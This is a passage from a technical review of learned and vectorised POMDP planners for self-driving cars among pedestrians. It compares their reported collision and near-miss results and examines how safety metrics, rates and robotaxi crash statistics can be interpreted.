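Most of the planners described so far have between a tenth and half a second to search. Since 2019, researchers have tried to use that time better in two ways. One is to train a neural network beforehand, so that the search can stop early without relying on a crude default policy. The other is to simulate many futures at once on a processor. By 2026, one planner could finish in 14 milliseconds. If too little planning time was causing collisions, planners like these should have fewer collisions.

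### A network trained on the planner's own drives

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019) wanted to search over steering and speed together in *LeTS-Drive*. Their car chooses a steering angle in steps of 5 degrees and one of the usual three speed actions. The pedestrians around it have hidden goals and make way as PORCA predicts. Even HyP-DESPOT can't search such a wide tree very deeply in 0.3 seconds.

They first drove the car in simulation with the older two-part design, using HyP-DESPOT only for speed. At each step they recorded the steering, the speed action and the total reward the car collected from then on. They then trained two neural networks on these records. The policy network takes images of recent positions as input and gives each action a probability. The value network predicts the remaining reward from similar images.

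During the drive, HyP-DESPOT searches the full set of actions with help from both networks. At each node it follows the action with the highest

u(b, a) + c · π(a | x) · √( N(b) / (N(b, a) + 1) )

Here π(a | x) is the probability the policy network gives the action. As in HyP-DESPOT's formula, u is the upper bound, N counts visits and c is a constant. Suppose the search has visited a node nine times and accelerated on eight of those visits. If the network gives accelerating a probability of 0.6 and an untried left turn 0.3, the bonus is 0.6c for accelerating and 0.9c for turning, so the search tries the turn next unless its upper bound is more than 0.3c below that of accelerating. At the edge of the tree, the search uses the value network's prediction instead of simulating a default policy.

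The table shows averages over about 1,000 simulated drives on small road maps. A collision can be with a pedestrian or an obstacle, and the time covers only drives that reached the goal within two minutes.

| Planner | Drives with a collision | Reached goal | Time to goal (s) | Decelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over speed only | 0.5% | 99.8% | 43.2 | 38.8 |
| Search over steering and speed | 1.6% | 77.4% | 33.5 | 53.8 |
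| Policy network alone | 1.2% | 94.6% | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| LeTS-Drive | 0.2% | 99.8% | 29.6 | 18.2 |

The second and fourth planners used the same search algorithm, actions and planning time. The unguided planner had about 16 collisions and LeTS-Drive about 2, a difference too large to be explained by chance. This is good evidence that the unguided car collided because its search was too big for the time available. The comparison isn't fully controlled, though, because Cai and colleagues gave the unguided search an extra reward for staying near a planned path.

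LeTS-Drive arrived 31 per cent sooner than the planner that searched over speed only, and braked less than half as often. Their collision counts, two and five, are too small to show which was safer. In one scene, a group was walking ahead of the car towards a similar destination, and LeTS-Drive steered round them instead of following.

### Letting the guided planner teach the network

LeTS-Drive trained its networks once, using a weaker planner. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Cai and Hsu (2021) trained them continuously. The networks start out random and guide the planner's searches as it drives. The planner's chosen actions and estimated values then become training data for the same networks. In a second version, the policy network learns by reinforcement from the simulator's rewards, so errors in the planner's model affect it less. Each version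 took about 20 hours to train on 300,000 decisions.

These planners were tested in mixed traffic in the SUMMIT simulator, where 110 trucks, cars, motorcycles and pedestrians cross Meskel Square without effective traffic rules. The hidden variables are each road user's intended route and whether they are paying attention. The car could reach 6 metres per second and had 0.3 seconds to make each decision. A near miss is a time step at which the estimated time to a collision is below 0.33 seconds.

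The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming three steps a second.

| Planner | Near misses per step | Mean speed (m/s) | Near misses per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyP-DESPOT | 0.0100 | 3.53 | 8.5 |
| Guided, trained once | 0.0085 | 3.16 | 8.1 |
| Guided, continuous training | 0.0057 | 2.74 | 6.2 |
| Guided, continuous training with reinforcement | 0.0066 | 3.00 | 6.6 |

All the guided planners drove more slowly than HyP-DESPOT, had fewer near misses and earned more total reward under the same reward function. By the test used throughout, this suggests HyP-DESPOT was driving too aggressively, although in 2018 it had been more careful than plain DESPOT. The near-miss rate per step somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because a slower car covers less ground in each step. Per kilometre, continuous training cut near misses by 22 to 27 per cent, while training once cut them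 by only 5 per cent.

The shortage of search time also mattered more in heavier traffic. As Cai and Hsu raised the number of road users from 44 to 110, HyP-DESPOT had more near misses and slowed down. The guided planner had fewer near misses than HyP-DESPOT at every traffic level, and its lead in reward grew as traffic increased, even though it searched smaller, shallower trees.

Search remained necessary even with good training. The policy network from the reinforcement version was fast but unsafe when driving by itself, because it had learned the benefits of speed from the planner's drives but not enough about avoiding collisions. Adding search corrected this.

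### When the network is too optimistic

A learned value can be wrong, and the search may act on it. Cai and Hsu therefore limit each prediction v at a new node to the range between two estimates:

v̂ = min( max(l₀, v), u₀ )

The lower limit l₀ comes from simulating the default policy in the node's scenarios, and u₀ is the usual optimistic upper bound. Without these limits, the planner seldom slowed down during training and had more near misses.

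The limits also restrict what the network can contribute. Suppose the network has learned that situations like the present one sometimes end in a collision, and predicts a value of −50. If the default policy happens to score −5 in the one or two scenarios at that node, the planner raises the prediction to −5 and loses the warning. Cai and Hsu prove that, given unlimited time, their search reaches the same policy as HyP-DESPOT would for the same K scenarios. Learned guidance reaches that policy sooner, but the plan can still fail to account for a collision that occurs in none of the scenarios.

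*HyPlan* uses a network's confidence to decide where to stop searching. One network predicts everyone's path, hybrid A* plans the car's path, and a version of IS-DESPOT chooses the speed. A further network, trained alongside the planner, estimates the value μ of each new belief. The planner runs this network ten times with random parts of it switched off. If the ten answers agree, its confidence φ is close to 1. With L₀ as a simple pessimistic estimate, the bounds on the node's value are

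U = μ and L = (1 − φ)L₀ + φμ

so the gap between them is (1 − φ)(μ − L₀). If μ is 0 and L₀ is −1,000, the gap is 1,000 with no confidence and 50 with a confidence of 0.95. A small gap ends the search there. Unlike DESPOT's bounds, these can be wrong, and a confident mistake could stop the search just before a collision.

The test scenes came from CARLA-CTS2, a benchmark of about 23,000 simulated pedestrian crossings in nine scenarios. A German study of real accidents had identified these scenarios as the most critical. Some include an oncoming car, and some include a parked car that hides the pedestrian. Half of the scenes were for testing.

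| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal (s) | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOT | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 | 251 |
| Network alone (NavPPO) | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 | 33 |
| LEADER | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 | 267 |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 | 161 |

HyPlan had a third fewer crashes than IS-DESPOT and fewer than half as many near misses. It examined about 16 beliefs per decision, compared with 543 for IS-DESPOT, and spent most of its planning time running the network. It also took 18 per cent longer to reach the goal, so some of the extra safety probably came from driving more slowly. HyPlan crashed less often than LEADER too, but over about 11,500 scenes that difference could be due to chance.

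Stopping the search early made HyPlan slightly less safe. The safest version, which didn't use confidence to cut the search short, also took the longest to compute. The least safe version didn't correct the network's confidence against its past errors, so it stopped searching too readily and took the least time.

Three other methods in the same comparison had crash rates between 13.3 and 13.8 per cent. All the methods except IS-DESPOT therefore had crash rates within about two percentage points of one another, although their computing times ranged from 33 to 267 milliseconds. This suggests that a lack of planning time did not cause most of the remaining crashes. Some may have been unavoidable, and HyPlan's model assumes that pedestrians walk in a straight line to their goals.

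### Many futures in one instruction

A modern processor core can apply one instruction to several numbers at once, which is called vectorised computation. The core used to test *Vec-QMDP* handles eight, so it can simulate the car's motion in eight possible futures at a time. This works well only if all eight futures need the same operation. If the car checks for a safe lane change in three of them, the computation for the other five has to wait.

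Robot motion planning had already gained a great deal from vectorisation. *Scaling Long-Horizon Online POMDP Planning via Rapid State Space Sampling* (Liang et al., 2024) built on a vectorised planner that finds tens of thousands of collision-free paths per second on an ordinary computer. Its POMDP planner uses these paths to suggest long sequences of actions. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) tested this approach on simulated navigation and manipulation problems and on a real mobile robot, but not on cars.

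A belief tree is harder to vectorise than a single path, because scenarios keep sharing nodes and separating. Vec-QMDP avoids this with the QMDP approximation. It estimates the value of a first action as

Q(b, a) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ [ R(s, a) + γ Vₖ(s′ₖ) ]

where s′ₖ is the state that follows in scenario k and Vₖ is the best value the car could get from there if it knew that scenario k was the true one. After the first action, each scenario has its own tree and needs nothing from the others. With 64 scenarios, the planner gives eight to each of eight processor cores, and each core works on its eight together.

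The planner chooses among nine long manoeuvres, each lasting 2 seconds, and searches 8 seconds ahead. In each one, the car follows one of three paths, such as its own lane or the next one, either exactly or shifted 1 metre to the left or right. A standard car-following rule sets the speed.

A second stage refines the trajectory with importance sampling, much as BoT-Drive does. To save time, this stage tests each candidate trajectory only in the scenarios that the same core handles.

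### Results on recorded city traffic

The tests used nuPlan, the benchmark of recorded driving mentioned earlier. Each scene lasts 15 seconds, and a score out of 100 combines safety, progress and obedience to traffic rules. Other road users either replay their recorded movements or react to the car.

The HyP-DESPOT in this comparison runs only on a CPU, whereas Cai and colleagues' 2018 version combined a CPU with a GPU. This CPU version is a parallel form of Hi-Drive, the serial planner from which Vec-QMDP was developed. All three planners used 64 scenarios.

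| Planner | Planning time (ms) | Regular scenes, replay | Regular scenes, reactive | Hard scenes, replay | Hard scenes, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Drive | 503 | 93.22 | 93.01 | 81.22 | 83.07 |
| HyP-DESPOT, CPU version | 259 | 93.26 | 93.07 | 81.82 | 82.83 |
| Vec-QMDP | 9 | 94.16 | 93.15 | 82.30 | 84.23 |
| Vec-QMDP | 14 | 94.36 | 93.22 | 82.84 | 84.23 |

Vec-QMDP matched or slightly beat the other methods in a small fraction of the time. Predicting other road users' movements now takes longer than planning, at about 51 of the combined 65 milliseconds.

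The safety scores come from the replay tests. If each score is simply the percentage of scenes that passed, the numbers of failed scenes are roughly these:

| Failure | Regular scenes (1,118), HyP-DESPOT | Regular scenes, Vec-QMDP | Hard scenes (272), HyP-DESPOT | Hard scenes, Vec-QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision that was the car's fault | 14 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Too close to a collision in time | 103 | 68 | 45 | 44 |
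| Left the drivable area | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

In regular scenes, Vec-QMDP clearly had fewer dangerous approaches. It also had seven fewer collisions in over a thousand scenes, which suggests an improvement but could be due to chance. In the hard scenes, there was almost no difference in safety. The paper argues that faster search helps most in hard scenes because it finds unlikely but dangerous events such as aggressive cut-ins, which is consistent with the overall scores but not the safety scores.

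### Why ignoring later uncertainty did little harm

It is still surprising that Vec-QMDP did as well as it did, since QMDP ignores the value of information.

The pavement example shows how this can lead to a worse choice. The man crosses with probability 0.49, and braking for him loses 5 points. Suppose the car can hold its speed now and still brake at the next step. QMDP assumes the car will know his goal by then and brake only if he is crossing, for an expected loss of 0.49 × 5 = 2.45 points. In fact, the next observation leaves the probability of crossing at 0.65 or 0.36, so the car has to brake either way and loses 5. Now suppose that slowing slightly at once loses 1 point but gives the car time to see where he is going. The expected loss is then 1 + 2.45 = 3.45, so slowing is better than holding speed. QMDP still holds speed, because it calculates the expected loss from doing so as 2.45.

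The mistake delayed the car but didn't make it less safe. QMDP still averages the value of each first action over all the scenarios, and the car replans at every step. At the last moment for braking, continuing leads to a collision in every scenario where the man crosses, and QMDP counts those collisions in full. A car using QMDP may therefore brake later and harder than necessary, but it should still brake if its scenarios include the crossing and its model correctly predicts how quickly it can stop.

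Vec-QMDP also had little opportunity to make this mistake. The car-following rule controls the speed, so none of the planner's nine actions is to slow down and watch. Two seconds is long enough to learn a lot. Six observations, each as informative as the pedestrian's first turn in the pavement example, would change even odds to about 50 to 1. The second stage restores some hedging, because the chosen trajectory has to do well in several scenarios.

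The rival planner, DESPOT, may have been making nearly the same assumption. Its scenarios separate quickly when many observations are possible, which is the problem Garg and colleagues set out to fix. If all 64 scenarios separate after the first action, DESPOT plans for each one as though it were known, just as QMDP does. The nuPlan results don't include how quickly the scenarios separated, but they probably did so quickly because many road users were following different predicted paths.

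These points explain why QMDP lost little, but not why it scored higher. It may have done so because it examined more futures. Vec-QMDP added about 1,683 simulated branches per millisecond to its trees, compared with 10.9 for the CPU version of HyP-DESPOT. Over their full planning times, they added roughly 24,000 and 2,800 branches. This difference is the most likely cause of the advantage in regular scenes, though nobody has tested it directly by limiting Vec-QMDP to 2,800 branches or giving HyP-DESPOT more time.

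Both planners used the same trajectories predicted by a neural network, so the difference between them can't come from better predictions. Better predictions may still explain why all three planners scored so well.

The benchmark may also favour QMDP. Its scenes come from ordinary city traffic, and the results don't separate dense crowds of pedestrians from other scenes. In the replay tests, which supplied the safety scores, other road users ignore the car, so the car can't learn anything by edging forward to see who gives way.

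Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston (2025), in *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, tested several planners on 60 simulated junctions. QMDP and DESPOT each avoided a collision at 56. POMCP avoided one at two or three more, too small a difference to show a real advantage, and DESPOT planned with only 32 sampled scenarios.

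QMDP did worse than DESPOT on Cai's simulated plaza, though it also handled each pedestrian separately. Garg and colleagues built a version of DESPOT that keeps every scenario at every node and changes only the scenarios' weights after an observation, so the uncertainty doesn't vanish. It outperformed ordinary DESPOT in a simulation of driving among many pedestrians. Uncertainty later in the plan therefore seems to matter more in crowds than the nuPlan scores suggest.

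### What more planning time cannot fix

Vec-QMDP's driving score stopped rising at about 14 milliseconds of planning, even when the planner had up to 100, so the time limit no longer causes this planner's failures on this benchmark. The car was still at fault for a collision in about 3 per cent of the hard scenes.

The extra speed was used to search 64 scenarios more thoroughly, not to sample more of them. By the earlier formula, an event with probability 0.01 is missing from all 64 about 53 per cent of the time. Importance sampling in the second stage can recover some of these events, but only those among the predicted trajectories.

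GPU planners can draw far larger samples. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, run up to 60,000 simulations in parallel with a planner called VOPP. Earlier parallel planners kept having to coordinate their simulations, because each choice of the best action depended on the results of the others. VOPP instead draws actions at random, with probabilities

π(a | b) = exp(ηΨ(b, a)) / Σ exp(ηΨ(b, a′))

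where Ψ is the current preference for an action, η sets how strongly the choice favours the preferred ones, and the sum is over all the actions a′. A whole batch of simulations can then run without waiting for one another, and the planner updates the preferences afterwards. In a batch of 50,000, an event with probability 0.001 would appear about 50 times.

On the partly unknown map that Cai and colleagues had used, VOPP scored 8.8 with 0.01 seconds per move, close to HyP-DESPOT's 9.3 with a full second. VOPP's score also levelled off, reaching 11.7 with 0.1 seconds and 11.9 with one second.

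Hoerger and colleagues also tested VOPP in a simulated hall with 300 people, each with a hidden trait. Shy people back away from the robot, and curious people approach it. The robot infers these traits from how people move, and it can yell to make them retreat. With one second per decision, it always reached its goal. It had no collisions when everyone was shy but averaged 0.8 per trip when everyone was curious, despite a 200-point penalty for each collision. The test did not compare VOPP with another planner, so it is unclear whether more search would have prevented these collisions. The robot could move in only four directions among people walking towards it, so some collisions may have been unavoidable.

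*Vec-QMDP* argues that GPUs are a poor fit for city driving because possible futures require different calculations when, for example, the car yields in one and overtakes in another. VOPP has not been tested on that kind of traffic, so whether GPUs are a poor fit for it remains an open question.

A faster planner could also use a more realistic model of how people move. *VOiLA* (Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaced VOPP's hand-written models with neural networks trained on simulator data, then compressed the networks so that sampling took up to nearly a thousand times less computation. With these models, a real four-legged robot found its target in all ten runs. The same method could give a car a learned model of pedestrians, but the model would not predict that people might stop halfway across the road or turn back if those in the simulator never did.

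## What collision rate, distance and deceleration measure

Bai and colleagues counted near misses in 2015, while *Vec-QMDP* reports scores out of 100. No formula converts one into the other, and even papers that both report a "collision rate" may count different things. The table shows how the measures changed.

| Year | Work | Safety | Progress and smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Bai and colleagues | "Fraction" of near misses (within 0.5 m at over 1 m/s), without saying of what | Travel time, total acceleration |
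| 2018 | Luo and colleagues (PORCA) | Collision rate in trials that reached the goal | Travel time, share of trials that arrived, number of speed changes |
| 2018 | Cai and colleagues | Collision rate, unit unstated | Distance (unit unstated), number of decelerations |
| 2019 | Luo and colleagues (scooter) | Collision rate, unit unstated | Travel time, total acceleration |
| 2021 | Cai and Hsu | Near misses per step (time to collision under 0.33 s) | Mean speed |
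| 2022 | Danesh and colleagues | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Distance (unit unstated), 1 divided by the number of decelerations |
| 2025 | *HyPlan* | Share of scenes with a crash or near miss | Time to goal |
| 2026 | *Vec-QMDP* | nuPlan score, which combines safety with progress and traffic rules | Part of the same score |

Near misses happen more often than collisions, so a test of a given size gives a steadier estimate of their rate. But definitions of a near miss differ. If a cart travelling at 1.1 metres per second passes 0.4 metres to the side of someone, that counts as a near miss under the 2015 definition but not under Cai and Hsu's, because the cart and the person were never on course to collide.

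The 2015 definition also excludes anything that happens at 1 metre per second or less. That was the top speed of the real vehicles in both 2018 papers, so neither vehicle could have had a near miss under this definition, however close it came to people.

A combined score is convenient for ranking planners, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. In nuPlan's hard replay scenes, *Vec-QMDP* scored a point higher than the CPU version of HyP-DESPOT and had about nine at-fault collisions, compared with about ten for HyP-DESPOT.

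### Why one measure is not enough

A parked car would have no collisions, no braking and zero total acceleration, so it would match or beat every planner in the table on both safety and smoothness. DESPOT came close to this in the 2021 driving test, where it had no collisions but almost never reached its destination.

In the PORCA tests, the constant-speed vehicle reached its goal in all 300 trials with the standing crowd and never changed speed, so it was perfect on progress and smoothness. But its collision rate was 0.177, or about 53 collisions if the rate is per trial.

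Deceleration is the hardest of the three measures to interpret. A car may brake often because it slows early for people who might cross, or because it notices them late. In the staged scooter scene, the safer run included two ordinary decelerations, while the other run ended in an emergency stop. The two runs could score about equally on a simple count of decelerations.

Total acceleration doesn't distinguish gentle braking from hard braking, because it adds up the sizes of all speed changes. Stopping from 1.5 metres per second and getting back to that speed adds 3 metres per second, however hard the car brakes. Bai and colleagues define the measure as a sum of speed changes but give it in metres per second squared. If their figure of 6.31 is a sum of speed changes, the cart accelerated or braked about 38 times per trip. If it is a sum of accelerations, the cart did so about 13 times.

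A threshold for hard braking separates the two kinds of braking better. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that must move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. They call a drive unsafe if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared or falls below 15 metres per second.

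This measure counts the trouble the car causes for others as well as its own emergencies, and it treats driving too slowly as a danger. Collisions couldn't serve as the measure because every simulated driver can always stop in time. A similar measure for a plaza might count how often a pedestrian has to jump back.

### Collisions per step, per metre and per trip

Suppose two cars each hit one person per 10 kilometres, one driving at 1 metre per second and the other at 2. The faster car has twice as many collisions per hour and per time step. Measuring collisions per time step therefore makes slow driving look safer than measuring them per metre does.

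This matters for the 2018 comparison, in which plain DESPOT travelled further than HyP-DESPOT and had 2.9 times its collision rate. If these are rates per step and the trials lasted equally long, dividing by distance corrects for the extra ground covered:

- DESPOT: 0.00177 / 12.49 = 0.000142
- HyP-DESPOT: 0.000612 / 10.03 = 0.000061

Dividing by distance lowers the ratio from 2.9 to 2.3, so DESPOT's extra distance explains some of its extra collisions, but most of the gap remains. If Cai and colleagues already divided by distance, the ratio stays at 2.9.

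A slow car also spends longer on the road, which can raise its risk per trip. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found signs of this when they increased the penalty for unsafe events. For two of the simpler planners, a higher penalty at some point failed to reduce the share of unsafe drives, although hard braking per kilometre still fell. They attribute this to the more cautious car taking longer to change lanes, which left more time for something to go wrong. A passenger cares about the risk for the whole trip, so the rate per kilometre isn't always the fairer measure.

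### How many collisions lie behind a rate

If collisions are independent and rare, a count of N has a standard error of about √N. The published rate and its margin of error therefore reveal roughly how many collisions there were:

N ≈ (rate / standard error)²

Cai and colleagues don't say what their error margins represent. If the margins are standard errors, the 2018 results come from about 78 collisions for DESPOT, 38 for GPU-DESPOT and 59 for HyP-DESPOT.

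The last two planners had rates of 0.000496 and 0.000612, each with a margin of 0.00008. The difference is 0.000116, and its standard error is

√(0.00008² + 0.00008²) = 0.000113

If the margins are standard errors, two equally safe planners would differ by at least as much as the two GPU planners do in about three out of ten such experiments. The gap between DESPOT and HyP-DESPOT is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals instead, the difference between the two GPU planners is about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence of a real difference.

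The margins also help identify the collision rate's missing unit. At a rate of 0.000612, about 96,000 units of exposure would produce 59 collisions. If each unit were a trial, the published margin on HyP-DESPOT's average distance would imply that single trips typically differed from the average of 10 by about 25. That is hardly possible for trips limited to 200 steps. If the unit is a time step, 96,000 of them make about 480 full-length trials. If it is a metre, they make about 9,500 trials. Both counts are plausible, so the rate is probably per step or per metre.

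Luo and colleagues show the collision rates from their 2019 scooter simulations only on a graph, with an axis running from 0.0001 to 0.0009. Each planner was tested in 15,000 trials, so if the rates are per trial, each point represents roughly 2 to 14 collisions. IS-DESPOT might have had 3 collisions against DESPOT's 13, or 2 against 8.

If two equally safe planners had 16 collisions between them, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2 per cent of the time. With 10 collisions, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11 per cent of the time. The evidence for importance sampling in driving would then be suggestive but weak.

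The paper's main driving result is much more convincing if its collision rates are per time step, but the paper doesn't state the unit. A trial lasted about 20 seconds, or 60 steps at three steps a second, so per-step rates would mean roughly 90 to 800 collisions.

Danesh and colleagues do state a unit, collisions per 1,000 steps, but it is probably wrong. They report a rate of 0.007 for LEADER, with a margin of 0.001 representing two standard deviations. By the formula above, that implies about 200 collisions, which would take 28 million steps at the stated rate. Each of the 400 runs would then have lasted more than six hours, yet the car travelled only 115 metres on average, if the distances are in metres.

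If the rate is 0.007 per step, the same calculation gives about 70 steps per run. At a third of a second per step, the car would have covered its 115 metres in about 23 seconds, an ordinary speed for city traffic. LEADER would then have collided about once every two runs. These figures are rough because the published margin is rounded to a single digit, but rounding can't explain a factor of a thousand. LEADER's advantage over the other planners is the same with either unit.

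### Zero collisions in 300 trials

The PORCA planner had no recorded collisions, but its true collision rate may not be zero. If the probability of a collision in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.01, so a planner that hits someone in almost 1 per cent of trials could still record no collisions. As a rule of thumb, zero events in n trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n.

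The result is better evidence when used as a comparison. In the scene with 150 people, the constant-speed vehicle hit someone in about 10 of its 300 trials, while the PORCA planner had no collisions in the 289 trials it completed. If the two were equally safe, there would be about a 0.1 per cent chance that all ten collisions would involve the constant-speed vehicle.

The published averages cover only trials in which the vehicle reached its destination, so the PORCA planner's averages come from 289 trials. Luo and colleagues left out 11 trials for PORCA, 27 for the planner that assumed pedestrians walk in straight lines and 55 for the distance rule. A collision in any of the excluded trials would not have affected the published collision rate.

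Leaving out these trials also lowers average travel times, so a planner that gets stuck in the most difficult crowds can have a shorter average than one that gets through them slowly. The distance rule's average among the 150 people rises from 183 seconds to about 215 if each failed trial counts as the full six minutes. With the standing crowd, no trial using this rule reached the destination, so the rule has no travel time or collision rate there.

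Luo and colleagues report the share of trials in which the car arrived, so readers can correct the travel times in this way, but not the collision rate, because they don't know what happened in the stalled trials.

### Matched speeds and trade-off curves

When one planner is faster and another is safer, their designers may just have chosen different trade-offs between speed and safety. One way to check is to run both planners at the same speed, as Luo and colleagues did with their constant-speed vehicle.

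Bandyopadhyay and colleagues instead adjusted the rewards until the travel times were close, as did Cai in his thesis. Either method compares the planners at only one speed, and a planner that is safer at walking pace may not be safer at twice that speed.

A trade-off curve covers a range of speeds. The experimenter runs each planner with several weights on safety, plots safety against progress, and joins the points to give a curve for each planner. If one planner's curve is better than another's along its whole length, that planner is better however much weight someone puts on safety.

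Sunberg and Kochenderfer drew such curves for their freeway planners, using five weights and 5,000 simulated drives per point. A planner that assumed every driver was typical usually reached the far lane but caused many unsafe events. Another planner learned nothing about individual drivers and treated their differences as new random noise at each step. It could be very safe, but it never succeeded in more than 80 per cent of drives.

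A POMDP planner that inferred each driver's temperament achieved a better trade-off between safety and progress than either alternative. Sunberg and Kochenderfer report that it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50 per cent. A designer can use the same improvement for extra safety or for extra progress.

The 2018 HyP-DESPOT test gives only one collision rate and one distance for each planner, and no planner beat another on both. HyP-DESPOT's lead in total reward holds only for the weights used in that reward. Testing each planner with several collision penalties would show whether plain DESPOT, with a larger penalty, could match HyP-DESPOT's safety at the same speed.

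In the scooter simulations, DESPOT's collision rate hardly changed when Luo and colleagues raised the penalty, so its points on a trade-off curve might lie close together.

### Testing with rare events

As planners get safer, ordinary simulation needs more encounters to measure their collision rate. Estimating a collision probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 per cent takes 10 million simulated encounters, by the relative-error formula given earlier, and nearly all of them end without a collision.

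Rare-event testing applies importance sampling to this problem. The tester uses it to evaluate a finished planner, whereas IS-DESPOT uses it to choose actions during a drive.

In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one encounter out of 1,000, and the car hits 1 per cent of those who do. The collision probability is therefore 1 in 100,000 per encounter. If the tester makes the pedestrian step out half the time, each encounter in which that happens gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. A simulation of 20,000 encounters then has about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, again 1 in 100,000. Its error is about 10 per cent, and it takes 500 times fewer encounters than a simulation with the natural step-out rate would need for the same error.

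In this example the tester already knows which event is dangerous. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, let a neural network find out:

1. They run a first batch of simulations and label each one safe or dangerous.
2. They train the network to recognise the conditions that lead to danger.
3. An optimisation program finds the most likely conditions in the dangerous region, including separate ones for different kinds of danger.
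4. They draw new simulations mostly from around these points and weight the results.

In a simulation of a self-driving car with one car cutting in ahead and another following close behind, the crash probability was about 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling needed 2.4 times as many simulations as the method did to reach the same relative precision. For a traffic-sign classifier that failed on about two in a million images, ordinary sampling needed 43 times as many, and about 650 times as many when failures were made even rarer. The method is therefore most useful for systems that are already fairly safe.

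The main danger is underestimating the crash probability. If the first batch misses a kind of accident, the network may classify those conditions as safe, and the second batch will seldom include them. Arief and colleagues also tested a version that deliberately overestimates the size of the dangerous region. It needed 13 times fewer simulations than ordinary sampling in the car test, but it gives only an upper limit, which was 5.3 times the true crash probability.

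As in planning, weighting can't correct a wrong model of pedestrians. In the invented example, if pedestrians really step out in one encounter out of 200, the true collision rate is five times the estimate.

Some driving tests select dangerous encounters but don't weight the results by how often those encounters occur on the road. The crash rates of 12 to 18 per cent in the *HyPlan* tests, for example, are useful for comparing planners in dangerous situations, but they don't estimate how often any of them would crash in ordinary driving.

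### Injuries per million miles

Robotaxi companies measure safety on public roads, usually as crashes per million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It derives its human crash rates from police-reported crashes and total vehicle mileage. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians than these benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

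Over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, though Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

The percentages come from small numbers of crashes. In a set of results released between these two, Waymo reports 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes, or 62 fewer. That implies about 67 crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 5 for Waymo's cars. With 5 crashes observed, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 to 12, which corresponds to a reduction of 83 to 98 per cent.

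The robotaxis must have driven between 56.7 million and 220 million miles, so their rate was about 0.02 to 0.09 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for human drivers.

Setting these numbers beside the simulated ones gives an absurd result. If HyP-DESPOT's 2018 collision rate is per metre, it comes to about one collision per mile, or a million per million miles. That is more than ten million times the robotaxi rate, but it doesn't mean the planner is ten million times more dangerous. The two figures differ in several ways:

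- The simulator counts any contact with a pedestrian, even at walking pace. The road figure counts only crashes that injure someone.
- The simulated car has a dense crowd around it for the whole trip. A robotaxi can drive for miles without anyone stepping near its path.
- Most of the simulated pedestrians in these tests walk on as though the car weren't there. Real people usually step back.
- The simulated car knows exactly where everyone is. A robotaxi's record also includes the mistakes of its sensors and the work of its other safety systems.

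Some of these differences make the simulated rate look worse and others make it look better, so no single correction factor would make the two rates comparable. Counting collisions per close encounter with a pedestrian, instead of per mile or per step, would adjust for the difference in crowding, but robotaxi companies would have to publish how many such encounters their cars have.

Road testing also takes too long to guide the design of a planner. By the rule of thumb for zero events, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show that its injury rate is below 0.1 per million miles. The 300 trials with the standing crowd, at 16 metres each, total about three miles.
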